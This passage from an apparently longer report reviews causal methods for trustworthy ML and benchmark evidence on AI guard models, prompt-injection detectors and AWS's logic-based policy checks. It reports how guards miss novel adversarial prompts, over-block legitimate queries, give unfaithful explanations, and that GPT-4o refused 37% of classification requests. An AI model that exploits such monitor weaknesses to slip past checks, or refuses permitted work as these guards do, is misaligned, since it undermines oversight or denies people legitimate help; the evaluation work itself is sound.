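Theorem 1 takes the policy as given. Choosing a policy can be difficult, especially when a model makes decisions about people and has to be accurate, fair, private and robust at once. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* that causal models are needed to manage conflicts among these requirements. Their paper offers definitions, an argument and a simulation, but no theorem comparable to those about guards.

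They describe each aim as a demand for stability, or invariance, when something changes:

| Aim | What changes | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age or race | The pattern of decisions |
| Robustness | The setting, such as a new hospital or population | The model's performance |
| Privacy | One person's record in the training data | The model's output, at least approximately |
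| Explainability | Irrelevant details of the input | The decision, which should still respond predictably to relevant details |

By contrast, a model can become more accurate by using any pattern that predicts the outcome in the available data, even a pattern that one of these aims rules out.

A small example proves that one of the conflicts is real. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will need to return within 30 days. It has 100 older patients, 50 of whom will return, and 100 younger patients, 20 of whom will return. It must flag equal numbers from each group, a version of a fairness rule called demographic parity. If it flags k patients in each group, it makes at least |50 − k| errors among the older patients and |20 − k| among the younger ones. These add up to at least 30 for any k, so even a hospital that knew exactly who would return would misclassify at least 30 of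 the 200 patients. Equalised odds, a different fairness rule, compares only patients with the same true outcome, so perfect predictions would satisfy it.

Other conflicts depend on the data. To protect privacy, a company can add random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. The noise reduces accuracy, often most for minority groups, because the model has fewer of their records to learn from. Protecting privacy can therefore conflict with fairness as well as accuracy.

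A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Binkyte and colleagues argue that it lets a company require stability along some paths but not others. In the hospital example, older patients might return more often both because they are sicker and because their insurance covers less follow-up care. The hospital could decide that using differences in health is fair but using differences in insurance is not. Demographic parity treats the whole gap of 30 patients the same way. With a correct graph, the hospital could block the insurance path and still use the health information.

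### A simulated hospital

To illustrate the argument, Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 artificial patients at three hospitals. Their equations contain five paths:

- Age affects laboratory results, which affect whether a patient returns. The authors treat this path as legitimate.
- Age affects the type of insurance, which affects whether a patient returns. They treat this path as unfair.
- Age also has a small direct effect on whether a patient returns, which they treat as unfair.
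- Each hospital's policies affect whether its patients return, and they treat this effect as legitimate.
- Each hospital leaves its own measurement artefact in the data, such as a quirk of its imaging equipment. The artefact has no effect on patients but indicates which hospital they attended.

In the formula for readmission, being in the age group coded as 1 adds 0.2 directly. It also adds 0.8 to the laboratory result, which the formula multiplies by 1.5, so the legitimate path adds another 1.2. The less favourable type of insurance adds 1.5.

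The authors used 70% of the patients for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For robustness, they held out the third hospital and tested each model on its patients. They compared five methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Predicts from age, laboratory results, artefact and insurance | Competitive accuracy; worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
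| Privacy noise | Adds random noise to all four inputs | Loses accuracy, and an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age and penalises differences between the age groups' average predictions | Strong fairness; notable loss of accuracy; very low explainability |
| Partial causal method | Varies insurance type in the training data and trains across several hospitals | Best on robustness; second to the full causal method overall |
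| Full causal method | Uses only laboratory results and the hospital's identity | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

As the argument implies, the fairness penalty weakened both the unfair insurance path and the legitimate laboratory path, because it could not distinguish between them. The model then relied more on the meaningless artefact.

However, several of the full causal method's wins follow from how the scores are defined. The explainability score is the share of variation in the predictions that comes from laboratory results and the hospital's identity. A model with no other inputs automatically scores 1.0, as the authors acknowledge. The fairness score depends on how much a prediction changes when the insurance type changes, so a model without that input must also score perfectly. Privacy is measured by how well an attacker can infer the insurance type, so removing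 it from the inputs helps both the fairness and privacy scores. The authors add that formal privacy methods could do better against other attacks, such as working out whether a person's record was in the training data.

The full causal method's win on accuracy is more surprising, because it discards age and insurance, which both affect readmission in the simulation. A likely explanation is that only this method received the hospital's identity. The hospitals' policy effects are 0.2, 0.8 and −0.3, while the average artefact rises steadily from 0 to 1.5 to 3.0, so a straight line fitted to the artefact can't reproduce the policy effects. The paper acknowledges the difference in inputs but argues that a practitioner with the graph would know to include the hospital. Giving every method the hospital's identity would show how much of the advantage comes from the causal selection of variables.

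In the first two hospitals of the robustness test, a higher artefact goes with a higher policy effect. A model that extended this trend to the third hospital would predict an effect of about 1.4, but the true effect is −0.3. The full causal method avoids the artefact, but it also has no data on the third hospital, and the graph doesn't contain the size of that hospital's effect. The partial method did better after training on four additional synthetic hospitals that the other methods did not have, so its result is evidence for varied training data at least as much as for causal knowledge.

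The simulation uses one graph and one set of coefficients, and the full causal method starts with the correct graph. The simulation illustrates how much a correct graph can help, but it cannot show how often a real hospital would benefit from a graph its staff had to work out themselves.

### Where the graph comes from

As with the loan applicants, records alone generally cannot determine the causal graph. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with basic insurance, of whom 30 return, and 100 with full insurance, of whom 10 return. In one model, basic insurance causes returns because it does not cover follow-up care. In another, a long-term illness both leads people to have basic insurance and makes them return. Both models fit the 200 records exactly. If the hospital gave all 200 patients full insurance, 20 would return under the first model and 40 under the second, the same number as before.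 More records of the same kind would not show which model is right, but an experiment that assigned insurance at random could.

Companies can also use expert knowledge, or compare settings in which different things have changed. *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, sorts methods by how much they require. Methods that build causal constraints into a model need an explicit or partly explicit causal graph. Methods that look for features that predict the outcome across many environments need weaker assumptions, but if every hospital in the training data shares the same hidden bias, they may learn the bias. Causal discovery methods try to infer the graph from data, but they too rely on assumptions about how the data arose.

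A mistaken causal graph can make a model less fair while appearing to justify it. Suppose patients with basic insurance get their laboratory tests later, when they are sicker, so the results partly reflect insurance, but the graph has no arrow from insurance to the results. The full causal method drops insurance and keeps the laboratory results, which would let part of the unfair effect through. The fairness score would also be misleading, because it changes insurance while holding the laboratory results fixed.

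Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that people may consider it unfair to use a causal effect even when the effect is real, so a correct causal graph still leaves a moral choice. For example, a graph can show that age affects readmission through health, but whether an insurer may charge more on that basis is a legal and ethical question. Binkyte and colleagues also accept that stronger privacy often reduces usefulness, whatever method a company adopts.

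A purely statistical method is often enough for a single aim. A lender can train a model without causal assumptions to approve equal shares of two groups in a fixed set of data, or to withstand a particular change that it has already observed. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that causal reasoning becomes necessary when several demands must be met together. That seems too strong for some trade-offs, because a company can measure accuracy and the gap between groups for many models and choose an acceptable balance. It needs causal knowledge to determine which part of the gap has a legitimate cause, or to predict how the model will behave after a change that its data does not contain.

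There is also evidence against the claim about robustness. In theory, the direct causes of an outcome should remain useful predictors when other parts of the system change, while coincidental patterns may break. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* and found that predictors built from causal features did not generalise better. One possible reason is that non-causal features often carry information that remains useful under the changes found in practice. Restricting a model to causes protects it against severe changes but discards that information. Binkyte and colleagues cite a theorem from Richens and Everitt that agents which are robust across environments must, under certain conditions, learn a causal model. The theorem does not imply that selecting a few causal variables will make a model robust.

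A causal graph is even harder to obtain for foundation models. The simulated models have at most four inputs, each with a clear meaning, whereas a language model may combine several concepts in one internal representation. Binkyte and colleagues therefore expect developers to rely mostly on indirect methods, such as training on pairs of examples that differ in one detail or rewarding answers that stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. These methods scale well but give weaker guarantees than an explicit graph.

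### Different specifications, different mistakes

Guards and causal models offer guarantees that depend on a specification. A guard needs an exact policy, and a monitor needs a complete list of harmful actions and control over every way to carry them out. A causal method needs a correct graph, or other assumptions that serve the same purpose, and a judgement about which paths are acceptable. The bound published for CausalArmor, a guardrail that uses causal attribution to protect agents, is also conditional.

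The limits have different causes, so they need different remedies. If a policy is undecidable, the text and the policy determine the right verdict, but no program can find it in every case. A company can narrow the policy or control actions instead of text. If two causal models fit the same records, the records cannot show which model is right, and a faster computer or a better program would not help. The company has to make a change and observe the result, or use knowledge from other sources.

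Mistakes in a filter's rules also differ from mistakes in a causal graph. A refund rule is correct if it matches what the airline intends and the law allows, so staff can look for mistakes by reading the rule and trying it on sample cases. Amer and colleagues urge policymakers to ask exactly what a guarantee covers. They warn that strictly enforcing a flawed rule can do harm by withholding information, such as a warning that someone needed. A causal graph also contains factual claims about the world, so everyone in a company can agree on one and be wrong. Rereading it won't reveal the mistake if the facts that contradict it are outside the company's records.

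## Benchmark tests of guard models

The theorems set limits on what any guard can achieve, but a business can't use them to find out how often a particular guard model makes mistakes. Researchers estimate that rate with benchmarks, which are collections of prompts or answers with labels such as "harmful" or "harmless". Most of these labels concern general harms like violence, fraud and hate speech, not errors such as wrong refund advice.

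### Training and scoring a guard model

Developers usually further train a language model on labelled examples. WildGuardTrain, a common choice, contains 86,759 of them. Training raises the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the probability it gives to "harmful" is then the score compared with the blocking threshold. Researchers call a model zero-shot if it does the same job from written instructions, without this training.

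Testers score a guard by running it on labelled prompts that were not in its training data, then counting the harmful prompts it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also measures the delay that a guard adds, and it distinguishes the pass rate from the attack success rate. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guard lets through. The attack success rate is the share that also draw a harmful answer from the model behind the guard, and it can be much lower than the pass rate because that model may refuse by itself.

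Many papers combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The maximum F1 score is 1, or 100 in papers that use percentages. F1 doesn't count the harmless prompts a guard correctly allows, so it can hide a large difference in false blocks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares its guard, ARBITER, with AprielGuard on a set of deliberate attacks and harmless prompts. Both caught 96% of the attacks, and their F1 scores were close, at 98 and 96, but ARBITER wrongly blocked 8% of the harmless prompts and AprielGuard 31%. The published figures imply about nine attacks for every harmless prompt, so false blocks had little effect on the score.

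### From public prompts to new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 935 of them harmful. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

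Part of that drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that passes nearly everything will score worse on the new set even if its behaviour doesn't change. The table below therefore separates harmful from harmless prompts for six of the ten guards. The last two columns are calculated from Young's totals and give ranges because Young does not report separate results for the ten harmless prompts in the new set. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

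| Guard model | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 92% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 88% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 66% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 94% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 97% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

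The three guards that did best on public prompts caught about half as many of the new prompts, or fewer. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points in Young's comparison, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and benign prompts.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts, a measure on which Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first. But a guard that performs badly on both old and new prompts can also show a small drop. The 5B model caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and passed only two-thirds of the harmless ones. IBM's 8B model caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and passed 88% of the harmless ones, so most businesses would probably prefer it.

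The guards may have done worse on the new prompts because they had seen the public ones in training. The new prompts were also less explicit and designed to get past guards. Young acknowledges that the results cannot separate these explanations, and puts the margin of error for the new set at about eight points.

In some errors, the guard gave no verdict. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B judged only 50% of harmful prompts correctly, but Young reports that it allowed only 12.5%. Most of the rest apparently drew replies that the scoring software could not read as verdicts. In about 11% of its responses, this guard answered the prompt like an ordinary chatbot, sometimes writing the material it should have blocked. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did the same in about 14% of its responses. A company can limit the damage by blocking every prompt that does not get a clear "safe" verdict, though this will also block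 more harmless prompts.

The format of an attack can affect detection as much as its content. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors of indirect prompt injection on attacks in emails and in tables. One detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables. PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai judged the best, caught 96% and 94%.

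PIGuard's precision was higher on the table test (88%) than on the email test (79%) because the table test had twice as many attacks. Both tests used the same 11,248 harmless prompts, and the precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of them each time. These were ordinary chat prompts, not emails or tables, so the tests don't measure how often PIGuard would flag a normal customer email.

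### Images, audio, video and other languages

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 183,977 samples from 37 sources and tested 15 models that can judge several media. On average, the models caught between 86% and 90% of harmful samples in text, images or audio alone, but 42% of those in video alone. The average for video rose to 93% when text and sound accompanied it, perhaps because the models could detect the harm from the words.

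Two models caught nearly all the harmful videos: the small general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and the dedicated guard MultiGuard. When Wang and colleagues replaced harmful inputs with blank videos, blank images, silence or filler words, both models flagged about half of the blank videos. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B also flagged almost every blank image and silent recording. Its high catch rate is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise harm. Several stronger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged almost none of the blank inputs.

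Averaged over the models, catch rates for deliberate attacks ranged from 41% to 92% across the benchmark's eleven sets of attacks. A company that reads only one of these figures could misjudge how well guard models work.

There is much less evidence on how guards perform across languages. Young cites earlier research in which guards consistently did worse outside English, but Young's own tests used only English prompts. NVIDIA's study of reasoning guards also used only English data.

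### Harmless wording and specialist questions

Guard models can also react to the wording of a request. Wang and colleagues paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless instructions whose wording is common in attacks. The guard models wrongly flagged an average of 46% of the image pairs, 29% of the audio pairs and 39% of the video pairs.

Safety training can make a guard model block more harmless content. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, its average score on deliberate attacks rose from 68 to 89 out of 100, but its false-block rate on the harmless image pairs also rose, from 25% to 47%.

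The same problem affects professionals whose ordinary questions contain alarming words. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a test made from Chinese legal and compliance queries, with 238 legitimate questions and 369 violations. One legitimate question asks whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. Laya, a small classifier with no training on such queries, blocked 85 of the legitimate questions, or 36%. CLM-8B, a larger zero-shot model, blocked 215.

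Chen also kept the sensitive terms in a prompt fixed while changing the words that mark it as an enquiry. Laya still gave a probability of violation above 0.88, which suggests it was responding mainly to those terms.

After training on similar labelled queries, Laya blocked one of the 238 legitimate questions and missed 6 of the 369 violations, down from 57 before training. Because the test included only 238 legitimate questions, the true rate at which Laya blocks such questions could still be as high as 2.3%.

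Chen presents this as an improvement in calibration as well as accuracy. A guard is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates, so that about 80% of the prompts it rates as 80% likely to be violations are violations. The average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percentage points. But better calibration probably doesn't explain the drop in false blocks. An older type of classifier, based on word frequencies, had a gap of 13.1 points yet blocked only 14 of the legitimate questions. Like Laya, it had been trained on this kind of query, and that training seems to matter more than calibration.

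Calibration helps a system decide how far to trust a verdict. Chen's full system accepts a fast classifier's verdict if its confidence is at least 0.70 and sends other prompts to Laya. In a live run of 130 prompts, the system accepted the fast classifier's verdict on 123 and blocked none of the 48 legitimate questions. Because there were only 48, the 95% upper limit on the false-block rate is still about 6%.

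The gains on legal questions did not carry over to other subjects. The zero-shot version of Laya blocked 347 of the 1,406 safe questions in a general Chinese safety test, and training on legal queries alone raised this to 380. Chen then added 458 general examples to the training data, which lowered it to 279, or 20%. The final version's accuracy on this test was 65%, compared with 67% for a guard that approved every question.

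Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness where the line between safe and unsafe is less clear. Four of their best guards averaged about 90% accuracy on obvious categories such as illegal activity and fraud. They averaged 73% on unlicensed professional advice, a category that matters to banks, insurers and clinics. They averaged 55% on other sensitive topics, including politics and ethics.

### What a 2% false-block rate means at scale

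Benchmarks usually contain far more violations than a company would expect from its customers. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 break its policy. Its filter has 90% recall and a false-block rate of 2%, which would be a good result on most of these tests:

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that break policy (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Permitted requests (999,000) | 19,980 | 979,020 |

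The filter blocks 20,880 requests, and only 900 of those blocks, about 4%, are correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests, 98% of its blocks would be correct, and its F1 score would be 94, compared with 8 in service.

The filter would need a false-block rate of about 0.09% for half of its blocks to be correct. Showing that a filter meets this standard requires thousands of harmless prompts, but many benchmarks have only a few hundred. Real rates also depend on the service, so companies also need to measure filters in production.

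A filter with low precision can still be useful if a block only sends the request to a second, slower check, because 20,000 unnecessary checks per million requests may be acceptable. But if a block ends the conversation, the filter turns away 22 legitimate customers for every violation it stops.

Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard in Young's test, caught 82% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless ones. On the same million requests, it would catch 820 violations and wrongly block about 88,000 requests, so fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct. Young's harmless prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations rather than unusually difficult questions.

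### Guard models that reason before they decide

Most guards produce only a label. Since 2025, researchers have also trained guards to write an analysis of the prompt before labeling it, hoping this will help with ambiguous cases.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model in two stages. They started with about 127,000 labelled examples from four existing datasets. For each example, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the prompt, the reply and the correct labels, and had it write the reasoning steps that led to those labels. They then trained a smaller model to produce both the reasoning and the labels.

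In the second stage, they ran the new guard several times on each example and kept the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They then trained it to prefer its correct outputs to its incorrect ones, giving more weight to examples it got wrong more often.

The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner averaged an F1 score of 84.1 across three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting harmful replies and recognising refusals. The abstract reports a lead of 5.74 points over GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, but the results table lists GPT-4o at 78.6, a difference of about 5.5. GuardReasoner led WildGuard, a guard model that outputs only labels, by about two points.

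GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage. Without step-by-step instructions, it refused 37% of classification requests, and Liu and colleagues scored every refusal by a general-purpose model as a verdict of "harmful" or "refused". This scoring fairly measures a general model's usefulness as a filter, but it does not cleanly compare how well the two models reason.

A better test of reasoning compares versions of the same base model. The base model scored 78.9 after training on WildGuard's labels alone, 83.3 after training on reasoning, and 84.0 after the second stage. This suggests that the reasoning data helped, although the reasoning model also trained on examples from three other datasets. A model trained on the labels from all four datasets scored only 67.5, mostly because it became much worse at recognising refusals.

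In *Safety Through Reasoning*, NVIDIA researchers Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) studied when reasoning helps. They trained versions of one 8-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning, and tested them on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies not seen in training, such as a ban on giving tax advice. They trained one version on an equal mix of examples with and without reasoning so that it could work in either mode.

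| Training and mode of use | F1, standard safety tests | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Mixed training, reasoning switched on | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Mixed training, reasoning switched off | 84.7 | 85.5 |

On standard tests, the mixed version did just as well with its reasoning switched off, so the benefit there seems to come from training on reasons, not from writing them during use. Written reasoning helped more with unfamiliar policies, and handling those is closer to what a business with its own rules needs. But nearly all of that gain came from one of the two custom tests, in which the policy may contradict what the guard learned in training. For example, a game company might allow insults that a general safety guard would block.

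Reasoning also takes time. In NVIDIA's tests, full reasoning added 171% to the time each check took, while one-sentence reasoning added 35%. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest turning reasoning on only when the policy is new or has changed.

Islam and colleagues, however, observe that reasoning guards do not consistently outperform guards that only give labels, and their experiments support this. They trained one model on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. In all nine comparisons, with ordinary training, a guard that wrote simple reasoning scored lower than one that wrote none. In one of them, the F1 score was 53 with reasoning and 81 without.

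ARBITER attributes the problem partly to how training counts mistakes. Ordinary training gives every word of the output equal weight, so a long explanation can outweigh the one word that states the verdict. ARBITER's training averages the errors within each part of the output separately and gives the verdict a high weight. ARBITER also writes the best case that a prompt is safe and the best case that it is unsafe, then compares them.

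With both changes, the reasoning guard beat the label-only guard in eight of the nine comparisons. However, Islam and colleagues did not report results for a label-only guard with the new weighting, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning. ARBITER took about 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a guard without reasoning.

### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

If a guard model blocks a customer and records a reason, an auditor may want to treat that reason as the cause of the block. This is justified only if the reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the verdict.

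The way developers train these guards is a reason for caution about the guards' explanations. For both GuardReasoner and NVIDIA's guards, a larger model wrote the training explanations after being told the correct answer. NVIDIA's team removed explanations that openly mentioned the supplied answer. The guards therefore learned from justifications of known verdicts, which may not describe how a model would have reached those verdicts on its own. This doesn't prove that the guards' own explanations are unfaithful, since a guard that writes its reasons first may use them in deciding.

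Islam and colleagues checked this link in ARBITER. Two annotators read its reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the written comparison agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of cases. In the rest, an auditor would find reasoning that did not support the recorded decision. Some of these comparisons may have ended before reaching a conclusion, because the guard could write at most 40 tokens (short pieces of text) at this step.

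ARBITER also lists phrases as its reasons for judging a prompt unsafe. To test whether it relied on them, Islam and colleagues deleted the phrases and ran the guard again, a simple form of causal attribution. On prompts from one dataset, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to 0.19. On prompts from another, the probability given by the version of ARBITER trained on that dataset fell only to 0.56, so other parts of the prompts must also have mattered.

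This is better evidence than a plausible explanation, because it measures a change in the guard's behaviour. But the test used only prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, so it did not cover false blocks, which customers are most likely to dispute. It also did not compare the results with those from deleting other phrases of similar length. Removing the harmful words from a harmful prompt should change the verdict of any competent guard, whether or not its explanations are faithful.

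Explanations can also vary from one run to the next. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai ran the judge model FlowJudge three times on the same tool requests by AI agents. The individual verdicts agreed only weakly across runs, with a kappa of about 0.27 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the F1 score was 0.5 each time.

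FlowJudge scored the same valid request 1, 2 and 1 out of 2. According to its first explanation, the request met every criterion but lost a point for missing details. The second time, FlowJudge gave the request full marks even though, according to its explanation, the request did not meet the criteria. Mozilla.ai notes that FlowJudge's developers did not design it for this task, so other judges may do better.

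An auditor can still use the written reason as a record of the guard's output and a guide to what to check. To find out whether the reason explains the verdict, the auditor would have to change the input, as with causaLens's agents, and run each version several times because verdicts can vary.

### Disputed labels, familiar data and self-published rankings

A benchmark measures agreement with its labels, which reasonable people may dispute. NVIDIA released two versions of an early guard model, Aegis, because its training data had a category called "Needs Caution". The defensive version treats these cases as harmful and the permissive version treats them as harmless. Neither is wrong, but the permissive version will score lower on a benchmark that labels such cases harmful, and the defensive version will score lower on one that labels them harmless.

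Liu and colleagues asked three people to review the cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark labels. The reviewers saw the guard's verdicts and explanations, and corrected the labels they thought were mistaken. On the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while the score of Meta's Llama Guard 3 rose from 68.5 to 69.4.

Some of the original labels were probably wrong. But the reviewers looked only at GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so they could correct labels in its favour but could not find cases where it had matched a wrong label. Its explanations may also have influenced them. A fairer review would take a random sample of cases and hide every guard's verdict.

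Differences between datasets can also look like failures of a guard. The version of ARBITER trained on the WildGuardMix dataset blocked 6% of the prompts labeled harmless in that dataset's test set and 38% of those in another dataset, AEGIS 2.0. The scores alone can't show whether the guard was less accurate on unfamiliar prompts or the two datasets define "harmless" differently.

Test prompts may also turn up in the training data. Chen found 28 prompts that appeared in both the training and test files of the legal benchmark, and removed them. Chen searched for identical text after standardising the format, so reworded copies could remain. Even without shared prompts, a guard has an advantage if its test comes from the same source as its training data. GuardReasoner was trained on parts of four collections, and other parts of those collections supplied several of its tests.

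Many rankings also come from people with a stake in the result. Liu, Islam and Chen, working alone or leading a team, each developed a guard that does well in their own comparison. *Omni-UBench* has three authors from Alibaba, whose Qwen models appear in the ranking, and another Alibaba model helped set some of the labels. A model from a different company, MiMo-V2.5, came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, and a buyer may have little besides the vendor's own figures for such products.

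Different tests can rank the same guard models in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues measured an average F1 score of 69 for Google's ShieldGemma-9B in detecting harmful prompts and 9 for the smaller ShieldGemma-2B. In Young's test the smaller model did better, catching 45% of harmful prompts against 32% for the 9B model. Young also found that the 2B model's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the template used for its instructions. Two vendors could therefore rank the same guards differently even if both reported their results accurately.

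A guard's rank also depends on the formula used. Wang and colleagues combine scores for catching harm, passing harmless requests and ignoring misleading cues. OmniGuard-7B came third overall with a score of 86, although it scored only 67 for catching harm. A company that cares most about missed harm would choose a different guard. It would learn more by testing its candidates on its own prompts, with the settings it plans to use.

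## Tests of logic-based checks against company rules

Guard models learn from labelled examples of harm, while a logic-based check uses a formal version of one company's rules, so it can look for errors such as bad refund advice. The best documented example is AWS's Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, describe how the checks work and report several experiments in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

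### From policy text to verdict

The process has four steps, and the first two take place before any customer asks a question.

1. **Translating the policy.** A language model turns the policy document into formal logic, which researchers call autoformalisation. The software splits the document into passages, and the model writes variables and rules for each. One variable might record whether the customer has travelled, and a rule might state that a customer who has travelled cannot get a refund. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
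2. **Vetting by people.** This step is optional. The software points out unused variables and contradictory rules. Staff can read the rules in structured English, which comes from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce mistakes at this point. They can also run tests. AWS recommends generated scenarios to test the rules themselves, and sample questions and answers to test the translation.
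3. **Translating each answer.** When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and claims. From "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", they should extract the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the claim that the park will admit them. Software then compares the meaning of the translations. The confidence score is the share of translations which imply that the claim holds whenever the premises do. By default, all three must.
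4. **Testing the claim.** An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together. To test a claim, it combines the policy rules and the premises with the opposite of the claim. If these cannot all be true, the claim follows from the rules and premises.

The check then reports one of seven findings:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises imply the claim |
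| Invalid | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |

Only "valid" counts as an approval in the experiments.

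### The park question

An and colleagues illustrate the method with a park's admission policy. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission price with credits, which the park sells in fives. Each credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1. Anyone who uses credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor finally spends.

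A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. The answer depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| Price after discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| Price after $10 fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of credits | none | $9.00 |
| Remaining cash payment | $32.50 | $23.125 |
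| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | about $35.34 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but has enough with 15 credits. The premises don't mention credits, so the rules neither prove nor refute the claim that the park will turn the visitor away. The check therefore returns "satisfiable" and gives one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both rated the chatbot's answer correct. Both assumed that credits would not help because they reduce the discount, and neither calculated the total.

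The finding is still milder than the customer might expect. The customer presumably wanted to know whether there was any way to get in, and there is, so the chatbot's answer was wrong. But the formal claim is only that the park does not admit the visitor, and it doesn't cover whether another way of paying would change that. A company that blocked only "invalid" answers would let this one through, although the scenarios contain the information needed to correct it.

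### The main test

To measure error rates, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. Their version has 377 right answers and 186 that the check should not approve. Of those, 112 contradict the document, for example because the team reversed a yes or no. Another 56 omit a necessary condition, 4 combine contradictory answers, and 14 respond to questions that the document does not answer.

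The team ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, because language models can give different results on different runs. The software translated the policies automatically, and nobody vetted the translations.

The check made 10 wrong approvals. AWS's researchers define the soundness score as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by all decisions, so

soundness score = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

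The check also approved 169 of the 1,131 right answers, a recall of 14.9%.

The team compared it with several other methods. The judge model was a language model that assessed each answer using written instructions. LINC and Logic-LM also translate text into logic, but they retranslate the background rules for each question. FACTS Grounding tests whether the source document supports an answer, and SelfCheckGPT checks for inconsistencies between repeated responses. The last column and the last two rows of the table are derived from the published counts.

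| Method | Right answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Soundness score | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS check, all three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| AWS check, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| AWS check, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Judge model, all three runs agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
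| LINC | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 (18.6%) | 33 | 98.0% | 13.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, by passage | 798 (70.6%) | 85 | 95.0% | 9.6% |
| FACTS Grounding, whole answer | 991 (87.6%) | 274 | 83.8% | 21.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 (86.3%) | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | none approved |
| Approve everything | 1,131 (100%) | 558 | 67.0% | 33.0% |

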